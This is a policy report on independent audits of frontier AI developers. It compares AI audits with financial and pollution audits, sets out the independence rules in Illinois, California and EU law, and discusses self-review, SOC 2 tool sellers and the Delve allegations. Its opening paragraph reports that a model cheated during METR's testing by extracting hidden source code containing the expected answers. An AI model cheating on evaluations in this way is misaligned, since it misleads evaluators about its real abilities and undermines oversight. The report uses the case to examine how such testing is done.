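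Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. Counting them all as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them all as failures could hide tasks it could do without cheating.

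Time horizons are also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that being a round number is not enough to justify a threshold set in hours.

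### Whether anyone can audit adequacy yet

Some people conclude that nobody can yet audit whether AI testing was sufficient. An audit compares something with agreed criteria, and few exist for sufficiency. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about the key risks. The Frontier Model Forum says that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Tests for misalignment are especially new. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that they have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not just whether it could.

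Experts disagree about basic methods too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubted the value of having people evaluate randomly sampled interactions, because this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. If they audited the same developer, they might well want different evidence.

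Standards are under development, but mostly for simpler systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a framework of interview questions, a scoring matrix and a report template for assessing both how an organisation built a system and how well it works. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, neither of which could help someone make a pathogen. Six experts gave mostly encouraging feedback on the framework.

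With so few criteria, an accountant would normally have to decline the job. There is also a risk that a developer will look for the expert whose methods are most likely to produce a pass.

Financial auditors already give opinions on uncertain matters, such as how many of the bed maker's customers will fail to pay. Two competent auditors might estimate different losses, but both can reject an estimate that the evidence doesn't support. Someone evaluating whether testing was sufficient can likewise reject a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, and explain where the uncertainty lies.

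METR's reviews are good evidence for this reply, because their strongest criticisms did not depend on a contested theory of AI risk. Experts can often agree that a test is inadequate even when they can't agree on what would be adequate. Anyone who understands the survey can see that "less than 50%" does not establish "very low", just as anyone who does the arithmetic can see that 2 harmful answers in 300 do not establish a rate below 1%.

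The comparison with accounting is weaker when an AI evaluator wants to give a favourable opinion, because AI evaluators usually lack the outside standards and early feedback that accountants have. "We found no serious flaw in the testing" is therefore easier to defend than "the testing was sufficient".

Secrecy can also make a well-reasoned opinion hard to use. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more honest than giving only a conclusion, but an outside expert still can't check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

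The objection seems to hold for certificates but not for opinions. Nobody can yet certify a frontier model's testing as adequate the way an accountant certifies accounts. But an evaluator could tell the hospital that the true rate of harmful answers to single, plain requests like those in the test is probably below about 2.1%, that the test does not establish a rate below 1%, and that nobody tried rewording the requests the model refused. Even if another evaluator worried less about the rewording, the hospital could still ask the developer to try it before signing a contract.

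## What independence requires

An opinion like this helps the hospital only if the evaluator was free to give a worse one. The hospital can't observe that directly, so it has to judge from what it can find out: who chose the evaluator, who paid, and what else the evaluator sells to the developer.

The international ethics code for accountants divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that auditors reach their conclusions free of influences that compromise their professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that they avoid circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that they had lost objectivity.

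An auditor can be impartial without appearing independent, or appear independent without being impartial. Suppose a biologist owns $50,000 of the developer's shares and grades the answers to its 300 prompts honestly. The hospital would still be right to discount the grades, because it can't tell this biologist apart from one who wanted to protect the shares. Another biologist might own no shares and still go easy on the developer out of admiration for its staff. Most rules deal with appearance, since a regulator can check who owns shares but not anyone's state of mind.

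### The five threats

The code groups the things that can bias an auditor into five threats. Any of them could arise in an audit of the invented developer:

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result. An audit firm might earn $300,000 from the audit and hope to sell the developer monitoring software for $2 million a year.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge work that the same firm did earlier, as the compliance firm would if it audited the biological test it wrote and ran.
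- Advocacy: the auditor has promoted the client's position. A firm might tell a legislative committee, on the developer's behalf, that its models are safe, and then audit them.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. A reviewer who shared an office with the safety officer for five years may accept a casual explanation for a missing log.
- Intimidation: pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. The developer might hint that a critical auditor won't get early access to the next model.

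The code requires the auditor to ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find each threat acceptable. If not, the auditor must remove the cause, apply a safeguard such as a review by somebody outside the team, or turn down the job. Familiarity will be hard to remove from AI audits, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a frontier developer. A second reviewer with a different background would help with familiarity, but would do little about the auditor's financial interest in a $2 million contract.

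### Enron and the ban on selling other services

The American rules on what auditors may sell to their clients followed the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company, in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

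*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning to AI evaluators. It says Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that consulting was the problem. The $25 million audit fee alone would have been a strong reason to please Enron. Later studies of other companies have had conflicting results on whether auditors who sell more consulting do worse audits.

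Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 201 bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company:

- bookkeeping;
- the design or installation of financial information systems;
- appraisals and valuations;
- actuarial services;
- outsourced internal audit;
- management or human resources work;
- broking, investment advice or investment banking;
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

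The PCAOB, which the same Act created, can add to the list. An auditor may still sell a client other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

The ban covers only audit clients, so a firm can install an accounting system for one company and audit another. Neither Illinois nor California has a comparable list of banned services for AI auditors. Such a list might include keeping the developer's test logs, building its monitoring software, running its internal safety reviews, and helping decide which models it releases.

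Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. The FTC's 2019 order gave a similar committee at Facebook a say over the privacy assessor. The Illinois Act doesn't specify who at the developer should choose the auditor, so it could be the executive whose work the auditor will examine.

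### Whether payment by the client destroys independence

If independence required that auditees not pay their auditors, hardly any financial audit would qualify. Defenders of client payment point out that auditors also have reputations and licences to protect, and that investors can sue them. The European platform audits give this defence some support, since the platforms paid for them and most of the 2025 reports were still negative overall. But X replaced the auditor that had criticised it most. A fixed fee gives an auditor little reason to flatter a client that has no choice of auditor, but much more reason to flatter one that can switch auditors the next year.

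The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

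Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $510) per audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the readings.

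The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
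- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the existing system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant below the legal limit. The changes cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In an earlier draft by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), 73% of the readings for airborne particles that auditors reported under the existing system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured again at those plants, only 19% of their readings fell in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for the auditors and 14% for the colleges, so the auditors had become much more honest but still reported suspiciously many narrow passes.

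The plants then polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants improved the most. The draft has a good explanation, based on the regulator's files. The regulator took its most severe actions, closure warnings and power cuts, less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest readings therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of severe action.

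Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firms reported more accurately at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so a regulator would have been wrong to sort firms into honest and dishonest ones. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, different incentives overcame much of that bias within two years.

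### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The fee also nearly doubled. The higher fee probably wasn't enough by itself, because an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

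The evidence about the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year, is weaker. After adjusting for trends over time, Duflo and colleagues find in the draft that auditors in the new system reported higher pollution once the bonus started, as expected if the bonus made them more honest. But in the same analysis, the share of readings they reported as within the limit also rose, by about 7 percentage points. Duflo and colleagues think their adjustment for trends worked badly for that measure. They may be right, but the result leaves the effect of the bonus uncertain.

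Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. If auditors were assigned at random but no measurements were repeated, plants could still bribe them. And neither measure would produce good audits if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. The experiment therefore shows that client payment corrupted the old system in combination with free choice of auditor, low fees and little checking, but not that it did so alone. Certification and rotation were already in place and did not prevent this.

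Inspecting the plants more often did less to reduce pollution than giving their auditors better incentives. The researchers also arranged for some plants to receive about four government inspections a year instead of two. In preliminary results from a policy report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

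### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. An AI audit differs from a pollution audit in at least three ways that matter here.

A college can measure sulphur dioxide again a few days later with the same equipment. Someone could also repeat much of an AI compliance audit, for example by rereading the log to see whether all 300 prompts ran on the released version. A judgement that the prompts were sufficient would be harder to repeat, because two good evaluators might disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator would then reward auditors for guessing what that person was likely to think.

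The market is also much smaller. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 active audit firms and hundreds of plants. Only six AI companies made the White House pledge, and few firms have the skills to audit them. If three firms were qualified and two had sold services to the developer, only one would be left, so the auditor could not be chosen at random.

The last difference is secrecy. A second auditor needs to see what the first one saw, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no provision of the Illinois Act gives a state body an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. The Act does exempt unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some. An official who has only the redacted version couldn't repeat the audit or hire someone else to repeat it.

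Repeat checks seem the easiest part of the reform to copy, at least for compliance audits. Illinois could have a second firm redo a random fifth of each auditor's checks, working on the developer's premises under the same security rules. Even if the developer still chose and paid the first auditor, that auditor would know that the second firm might check the same log.

### What the statutes require

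The laws in Illinois, California and the EU all let the auditee pay. They differ mostly in the other ties they forbid.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Large developers and their yearly auditors, from 2028 | Organisations that seek a state designation | Anyone who sells an AI audit for compliance with California law, from 2029 | Auditors of very large platforms and search engines |
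| Financial interest | Neither side may have one in the other | Financial relationships must not affect judgement | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | No conflicts of interest with the platform or connected companies |
| Fees | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Reasonable market rates, not tied to the result | Reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict | Platform pays, but not according to the result |
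| Employment | No ban, but the report must list staff conflicts | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit, and a 12-month wait for some former employees of the auditee | No specific rule |
| Other services | No specific rule | No specific rule | No auditing of the auditor's own work | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
| Longest run | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10 years in a row |

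The Illinois Act has the firmest ban on financial interests but does not define the term. Shares clearly count, but it's less clear whether a contract for other services does. The Act lets a developer "compensate a third party for its services" and does not limit those services to the audit. A developer could argue that this allows a firm to earn $300,000 from auditing and $2 million from consulting. An opponent could reply that the Act calls for an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards, and that accountants' standards restrict such arrangements. The Attorney General or a court may have to decide.

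Read literally, the ban could also be too broad. It has no minimum amount, so a large accounting firm whose pension fund held a few Google shares might be unable to audit Google. Yet the ban applies to "the third party", which probably means the firm rather than its individual auditors. If a lead auditor used to work for the developer and still owned $1 million of its shares, the report would have to list the conflict, but the Act does not expressly remove that person from the audit. Koivula and Tlaie think such cases are likely, because some evaluators will come from AI companies and employees often cannot sell their shares for years.

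California's SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a voluntary designation for "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to hire. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the designation by January 2028. Besides the financial rules, the agency must consider whether an organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. That phrase could cover an evaluator that can't work without the developer's computers, although the agency has yet to interpret it. Designated organisations must report changes in their funding each year.

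AB 1405 applies more widely, since from 2029 nobody may sell a covered audit in California without registering. Its text, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from examining a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie to it that an observer could reasonably expect to compromise their judgement. This resembles the accountants' test of appearance. It is more flexible than the Illinois ban, and would probably cover both the lead auditor's shares and a fee that depends on the result, which the law does not mention separately. But a test of what is reasonable is harder to enforce than a plain ban. Accountants who follow their profession's independence rules count as meeting this test.

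AB 1405 is also the only one of the four laws with detailed rules on auditors working for the companies they audit. An individual may not seek or accept work with the auditee while taking part in the audit. Somebody who held a job there with material responsibility for the matters under audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit. The enacted text leaves this out, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately ask the developer for a job. A year's wait might discourage some good people from becoming auditors, but the gap seems serious because developers pay so well.

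The European rule on other services is the clearest of the four. An auditor must not have sold the platform services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the next 12. The auditor therefore can't expect a consulting contract as a reward for a lenient audit. But the rule covers only related services, so a firm could still advise the platform on its taxes. The 10-year limit is much longer than Gujarat's three-year limit, though American law has no such limit on audit firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of mandatory rotation around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley, without success.

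None of these laws stops the auditee from choosing its auditor or provides for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. They mostly rely on the kinds of safeguards that Gujarat already had when 29% of its readings were false.

### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator can refuse all payment and still need a developer's goodwill, most obviously for access to models. A developer that dislikes a report on one model can give the evaluator less time with the next. For a non-profit whose reputation depends on testing new models early, this would hurt at least as much as losing a fee. The Illinois auditor has more protection because the Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, whereas a voluntary evaluator has only what its contract provides.

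Confidentiality terms create another kind of dependence. In Illinois, the developer may impose them on the auditor, along with limits on copying documents. These restrictions are reasonable when the documents describe how to misuse a model. But if the developer publishes a summary that makes the audit sound better than it was, an auditor who signed a broad confidentiality agreement may be unable to correct it in public. The contract could prevent this by letting the auditor publish a correction that reveals no protected details.

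Free computing credit is a payment in kind. Sending 300 prompts costs very little, but running a model as an agent for hours, hundreds of times over, can be expensive. If a developer gives an evaluator $200,000 of credit and decides each year whether to renew it, the evaluator has much the same reason to soften its criticism as if it had received cash. The threat to independence would be smaller if every qualified evaluator had a right to the credit. Europe has moved in that direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing.

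Hopes of future work are harder to regulate because there may be no written agreement. An audit firm may want to be hired again next year, and its staff may want jobs at the company they audit. Kahn notes that the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

The small number of customers makes all of this worse. The accountants' code treats dependence on one client as a threat in itself. If a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm has to consider having an outside accountant review its work, and after five years it must normally give up the client. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House pledge, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its fees from every client and exceed the threshold with all six. A large accounting firm would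 be far below the threshold, but would have many more other services it might hope to sell to the same clients.

### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

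This would remove the direct tie between a developer and its evaluator, as the central pool did in Gujarat. Developers would still have some influence if they could withdraw their contributions or help decide who qualifies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. That may be the fastest way to start, but a compulsory levy would be safer in the long run. The law would also have to change before the fund could choose the Illinois auditor against a developer's wishes, because the Act requires the developer to retain one itself.

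A regulator could instead choose the auditors while the companies keep paying them. In their policy report, Duflo and colleagues recommend that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors at random every year, set how they are paid, and hire outside experts to repeat some of their work. Governments could also fund evaluations directly, as the UK already does through its AI Security Institute. A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it may need their cooperation, and ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a harsh report.

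Philanthropy has covered part of the cost so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI auditing and helps write standards for it, relies on philanthropy. Miles Brundage, who led the work on the four assurance levels, co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund two years of work, according to Kahn. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not plan to become a commercial auditor.

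No frontier AI developer is among AVERI's donors, and no donor provides a majority of its money, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. The donors include foundations, individuals, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. AVERI had also received offers of free model use from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

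Refusing money from developers and their executives is sensible, but it leaves some ties in place. An employee who donates may own a good deal of the employer's stock, and free model use is worth money. Getting it from five companies is better than getting it from one, since AVERI could lose any one of them and carry on. Another donor with a stake in audits is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and writes standards for AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that it values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. It therefore has a reason to want audits that use its own criteria, though no obvious reason to want lenient ones.

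## When a firm audits evidence it produced

A firm that owns no shares in a developer and earns a fixed fee could still be badly placed to judge the developer's test results if it produced them. This is the threat of self-review, and the compliance firm in the invented case would face it if it audited its own 300-prompt test. Explaining why people shouldn't mark their own work helps with less obvious cases, such as a firm that sold the developer its logging software.

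### Why a clean report is worth less

The case against self-review has three premises:

- A clean report adds confidence only if the auditor would probably have reported a fault had there been one.
- A firm that produced the evidence loses by finding fault with it.
- The firm's auditors tend to share the blind spots of the colleagues who produced the evidence, so they are less likely to notice a fault.

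If these claims are true, a clean report from the firm that produced the evidence should reassure readers less than the same report from an equally skilled outsider.

The compliance firm has a lot to lose by reporting that its own test was too weak. If it charged $200,000 for the biological test, the developer may demand a free repeat. Other clients will wonder whether their tests were too weak as well. If somebody has already misused the model, a victim's lawyer could quote the report in court.

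Even an honest firm can have blind spots. Suppose its staff wrote 300 single, direct requests because it never occurred to them that a user might ask in small steps. When they review the list as auditors, they will probably miss this again.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 developers have each paid for a biological test, and that 20 of the tests are defective, meaning too weak to support the safety conclusion. Suppose also that auditors never find fault with a sound test. Outside auditors who catch 80% of the defective tests will report 16 and miss 4. They will give clean reports to those 4 and to the 80 sound tests, so 4 of the 84 tests with clean reports, or 4.8%, will be defective.

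Now suppose that the firms that ran the tests also audit them, and catch only 20% of defects. They miss 16 of the 20 defects, so 16 of their 96 clean reports, or 16.7%, are wrong. Without the audits, a reader would have put the chance of a defect at 20%, so a clean report barely helps.

In general, if p is the share of tests that are defective and c is the share of defects that the auditor catches and reports, the chance of a defect after a clean report is

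p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

The catch rate c depends on both noticing a defect and being willing to report it, so an honest firm can still be a poor auditor of its own tests. A firm that notices 40% of the defects in its own work and reports half of those has a catch rate of 20%. If it reported every defect it noticed, its catch rate would rise to 40%, and the chance of a defect after a clean report would fall from 16.7% to 13.0%, less than a third of the way to the outsiders' 4.8%.

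The comparison doesn't depend much on the other assumptions. If the outsiders wrongly faulted 10% of the sound tests, their figure would be 5.3% instead of 4.8%. If only 5% of tests were defective, the figures would be 1.0% for the outsiders and 4.0% for the firms auditing themselves.

A compliance firm that ran a test could be better than an outsider at noticing some of its faults. For example, the firm knows whether anyone reworded the requests the model refused, while an outsider might have to work this out from the logs. But these are also the faults the firm would least like to publish, and an outside auditor can learn much of what the firm knows by interviewing its staff.

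A firm also has a reputation to protect, and would look worse if it hid a fault that later came out than if it had disclosed the fault itself. This should discourage it from hiding faults that somebody else is likely to find, but years may pass before anyone else finds a fault in a test for dangerous abilities.

A firm's criticism of its own work still deserves attention. If the compliance firm reported that its test was inadequate, the hospital should believe it, because the firm had a strong incentive to report the opposite.

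### Four cases under California's rule

California's AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from conducting an audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, according to the enacted text that CalMatters reproduces. That work includes any system, process, control or assessment that the auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". The clause has no time limit, so it would cover a test the auditor wrote five years earlier if the developer still used it.

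From 2029 the rule will apply to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed the safety framework required by SB 53 should fall under the rule, but a voluntary audit under the White House pledge might not.

The easiest case is the compliance firm that wants to audit the biological test it designed and ran. It can't, because it would be reviewing its own work. It could perhaps take a narrower job that avoids this problem, such as checking whether the safety officer signed the release. But it could not check whether all 300 prompts ran on the released version. Although that check requires no knowledge of biology, it would still be self-review, because the firm ran the prompts and kept the log.

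Monitoring software is harder to audit. Suppose a firm sells the developer a filter that blocks dangerous requests and logs each decision. The firm then audits the filter by sampling 59 log entries, all of which show that it worked. If the filter stops logging when it is overloaded, a sample from the log can't reveal the missing requests. An outsider might compare the log with the developer's billing records and find that customers paid for 10 million requests when the log contains only 9.6 million. The firm's own auditors could make the same comparison, but they would be looking for a bug in their employer's product.

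The seller might argue that AB 1405 doesn't apply because the seller designed the filter for the whole market and not "for the auditee". That argument would be weaker if the seller also installed or ran the filter for the developer. The audit does seem to require the seller to evaluate its own work, since anyone who relies on a log has to decide whether it is complete.

A third firm drafts the developer's safety framework and later checks whether the developer followed it. This seems fairly harmless for clear requirements, because a compliance auditor takes the framework as given. Whether the safety officer signed, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote the rule requiring a signature. But some of the framework's promises will need interpretation. If it promises "appropriate testing", an outside auditor might report that nobody can check this. That would be a criticism of the drafting, so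 the firm that wrote the framework is more likely to decide that whatever the developer did was appropriate.

A firm that drafted the framework would also be evaluating its own ideas if its audit covered the design of the controls. AB 1405 would probably bar that audit if the firm wrote a material part of the framework, though correcting the grammar shouldn't count as material. The law is less clear about a check limited to whether staff followed the written steps.

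In the last case, an auditor that had no part in the developer's testing writes 200 new prompts and runs them as part of its audit. This is ordinary audit work, like a financial auditor's independent estimate of how many of the bed maker's customers won't pay. It resembles self-review because the auditor draws a conclusion from evidence it produced, but the auditor is checking the developer's claim that the model is safe. If the new prompts show that the claim is wrong, the auditor loses nothing, because it never sold the developer the work behind that claim.

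The auditor's 200 prompts could still be bad. Readers need some way to check the prompts, such as a published description of the method, but nobody has told them that an outsider already checked. AB 1405 shouldn't bar this testing, since the auditor runs the prompts to form its own opinion and not as part of the developer's controls. A reading that did bar it would prevent auditors from gathering evidence.

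### Where fresh testing becomes self-review

The difference depends on whether the developer used the work to run its business or make its own safety decisions before the auditor judged them. This can change over time. If the developer adopts the auditor's 200 prompts as its release test for the next model, the auditor will be examining its own test the following year.

Advice causes a similar problem. AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, and Illinois law calls for recommendations on improving compliance. An auditor that says the test should include requests spread over several messages has given the kind of advice these laws cover. If it also writes those requests and sets the pass mark, it has designed the control. Sending the developer a few example requests falls between these two, and people could reasonably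 disagree about whether that help is material.

Continuous auditing makes the distinction even harder to draw. Brundage and colleagues want audits to combine periodic assessments with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour, because a finding can go out of date within days. That is a good reason for an auditor to keep monitoring, but if the developer cuts its own monitoring team because the auditor's system already raises alarms, the auditor is operating one of the developer's safeguards. An auditor could prevent this by checking each year that the developer would still catch problems without the auditor's system.

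AB 1405 requires licensed accountants to follow only their profession's own independence rules, so its clause on self-review doesn't apply to them. Where the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has no specific rule, a safeguard may be enough to let an accountant take the job, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. An accounting firm that had helped draft a framework might therefore be allowed to audit it with safeguards, while a specialist AI firm that had done the same would be barred outright. Legislators may have wanted to avoid giving accountants two sets of rules, but both firms would have the same blind spots.

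### Whether Illinois law covers self-review

The Illinois audits begin a year before California's rule takes effect. SB 315 bans financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and fees that depend on the result, but it has no clause on self-review. It is unclear whether the Act's more general wording also stops a firm from auditing its own work.

The Act requires an "independent audit" consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It also has a separate ban on financial interests, which would be unnecessary if "independent" meant only that the auditor had no financial interest. Accountants count self-review as a threat to independence, so a court could easily conclude that an auditor examining its own test is not independent.

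The list of topics that a framework must cover also suggests that legislators pictured the outside tester and the auditor as different parties, though they didn't write that down. One topic is how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The auditor examines compliance with the whole section, including this part of the framework. If one firm is both tester and auditor, it has to report on whether the developer used it as promised.

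A developer that wanted to use one firm for both jobs could reply that the legislators banned only the conflicts they wanted to ban and required disclosure of the rest. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which would be odd if every conflict disqualified the auditor. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is also a term from financial auditing, and it isn't clear how much of the accountants' ethics code applies to an auditor who is not an accountant. Even accountants can often address a threat to their independence by adding a safeguard.

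The Act probably bars the firm that ran the biological test from auditing it, but clearly allows an auditor to run new tests. The Act may or may not allow the software seller and the framework's drafter to audit. The drafter has the better chance, because it can argue that it takes the framework as given. The developer bears much of the risk, because it must retain an independent auditor and could face a penalty if a court decides that it didn't. A cautious developer would follow California's clause in Illinois too, and choose its 2028 auditor before giving every qualified firm other work.

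### Security audits and the firms that sell the evidence

Software companies have already faced many of these conflicts. Before trusting a small software company with its data, a bank or hospital often asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Many companies now buy software that helps them set up and monitor these controls and collect the evidence the accountant will examine.

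The sellers soon began to offer audits too. Pierce (2022), in *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools*, reported more than $200 million of venture capital investment in the tools, and noted that some sellers offered affiliated audit firms or low-cost "bundled audits". Thoropass, a New York company, has both the software and a licensed accounting firm. According to a promotional profile, YesPress' *Thoropass*, the software collects the evidence and monitors the controls, the in-house accountants do the audit, and customers report finishing up to 60% faster.

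Some of that speed may be harmless, because an auditor who knows the software wastes less time asking for files in the right format. But the arrangement closely resembles the monitoring software case, because the accountants rely on evidence from a product their own company sells. The profile gives no reason to think that they don't test it thoroughly, but a customer's bank can't easily tell whether they do.

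Accountants noticed the problem early. Grant Thornton, a large accounting firm, warned that when a tool seller and an accounting firm go into business together, an audit based on the tool's information may face a self-review threat. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* reports that the AICPA also reminded the industry of the risk of audit providers reviewing their own work, as audit-preparation firms and audit firms moved into each other's business.

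An auditor can also become dependent on a seller without sharing an owner. The guidance in the Journal of Accountancy, from April 2026, describes contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence or its ability to meet professional standards:

- the seller sends the auditor a large share of its clients;
- the seller sets the audit fee as part of a package, or can change it alone;
- the seller may watch the audit work or sit in on the auditor's talks with the client;
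- the auditor must finish by a fixed date, whatever it finds;
- the auditor has to pay the seller for access to evidence;
- the auditor and the seller promise not to disparage each other.

The ban on disparagement seems especially bad. An auditor that discovers the software drops log entries has to tell the client, but the contract may discourage it from doing so. AB 1405's clause on self-review wouldn't cover this arrangement, because the evidence is another firm's work. But the law's broader ban on compromising relationships, as worded, isn't limited to relationships with the auditee, so it could cover an AI auditor that got most of its clients from one compliance firm.

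### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of generating fake compliance reports, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the whistleblower also accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc. reported that several clients, including the software company Lovable, had announced that they were moving to rivals.

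Delve disputes the allegations, which come from an anonymous writer and remain unproven. The company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and that only they issue the final reports. It added that customers may choose an auditor from its network or bring their own. The founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, wrote that the posts mischaracterised Delve's policy templates and that every compliance platform uses such templates.

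The reply about templates is reasonable as far as it goes. Two small companies that use the same cloud provider may well need nearly identical password policies, and their audit reports may look alike for that reason. The reply about auditors doesn't fully address the allegation, which is that the auditors didn't do the testing. A licensed auditor's signature shows who took responsibility for a report, not who did the testing. To settle that, someone would have to examine the auditors' working papers or repeat the tests.

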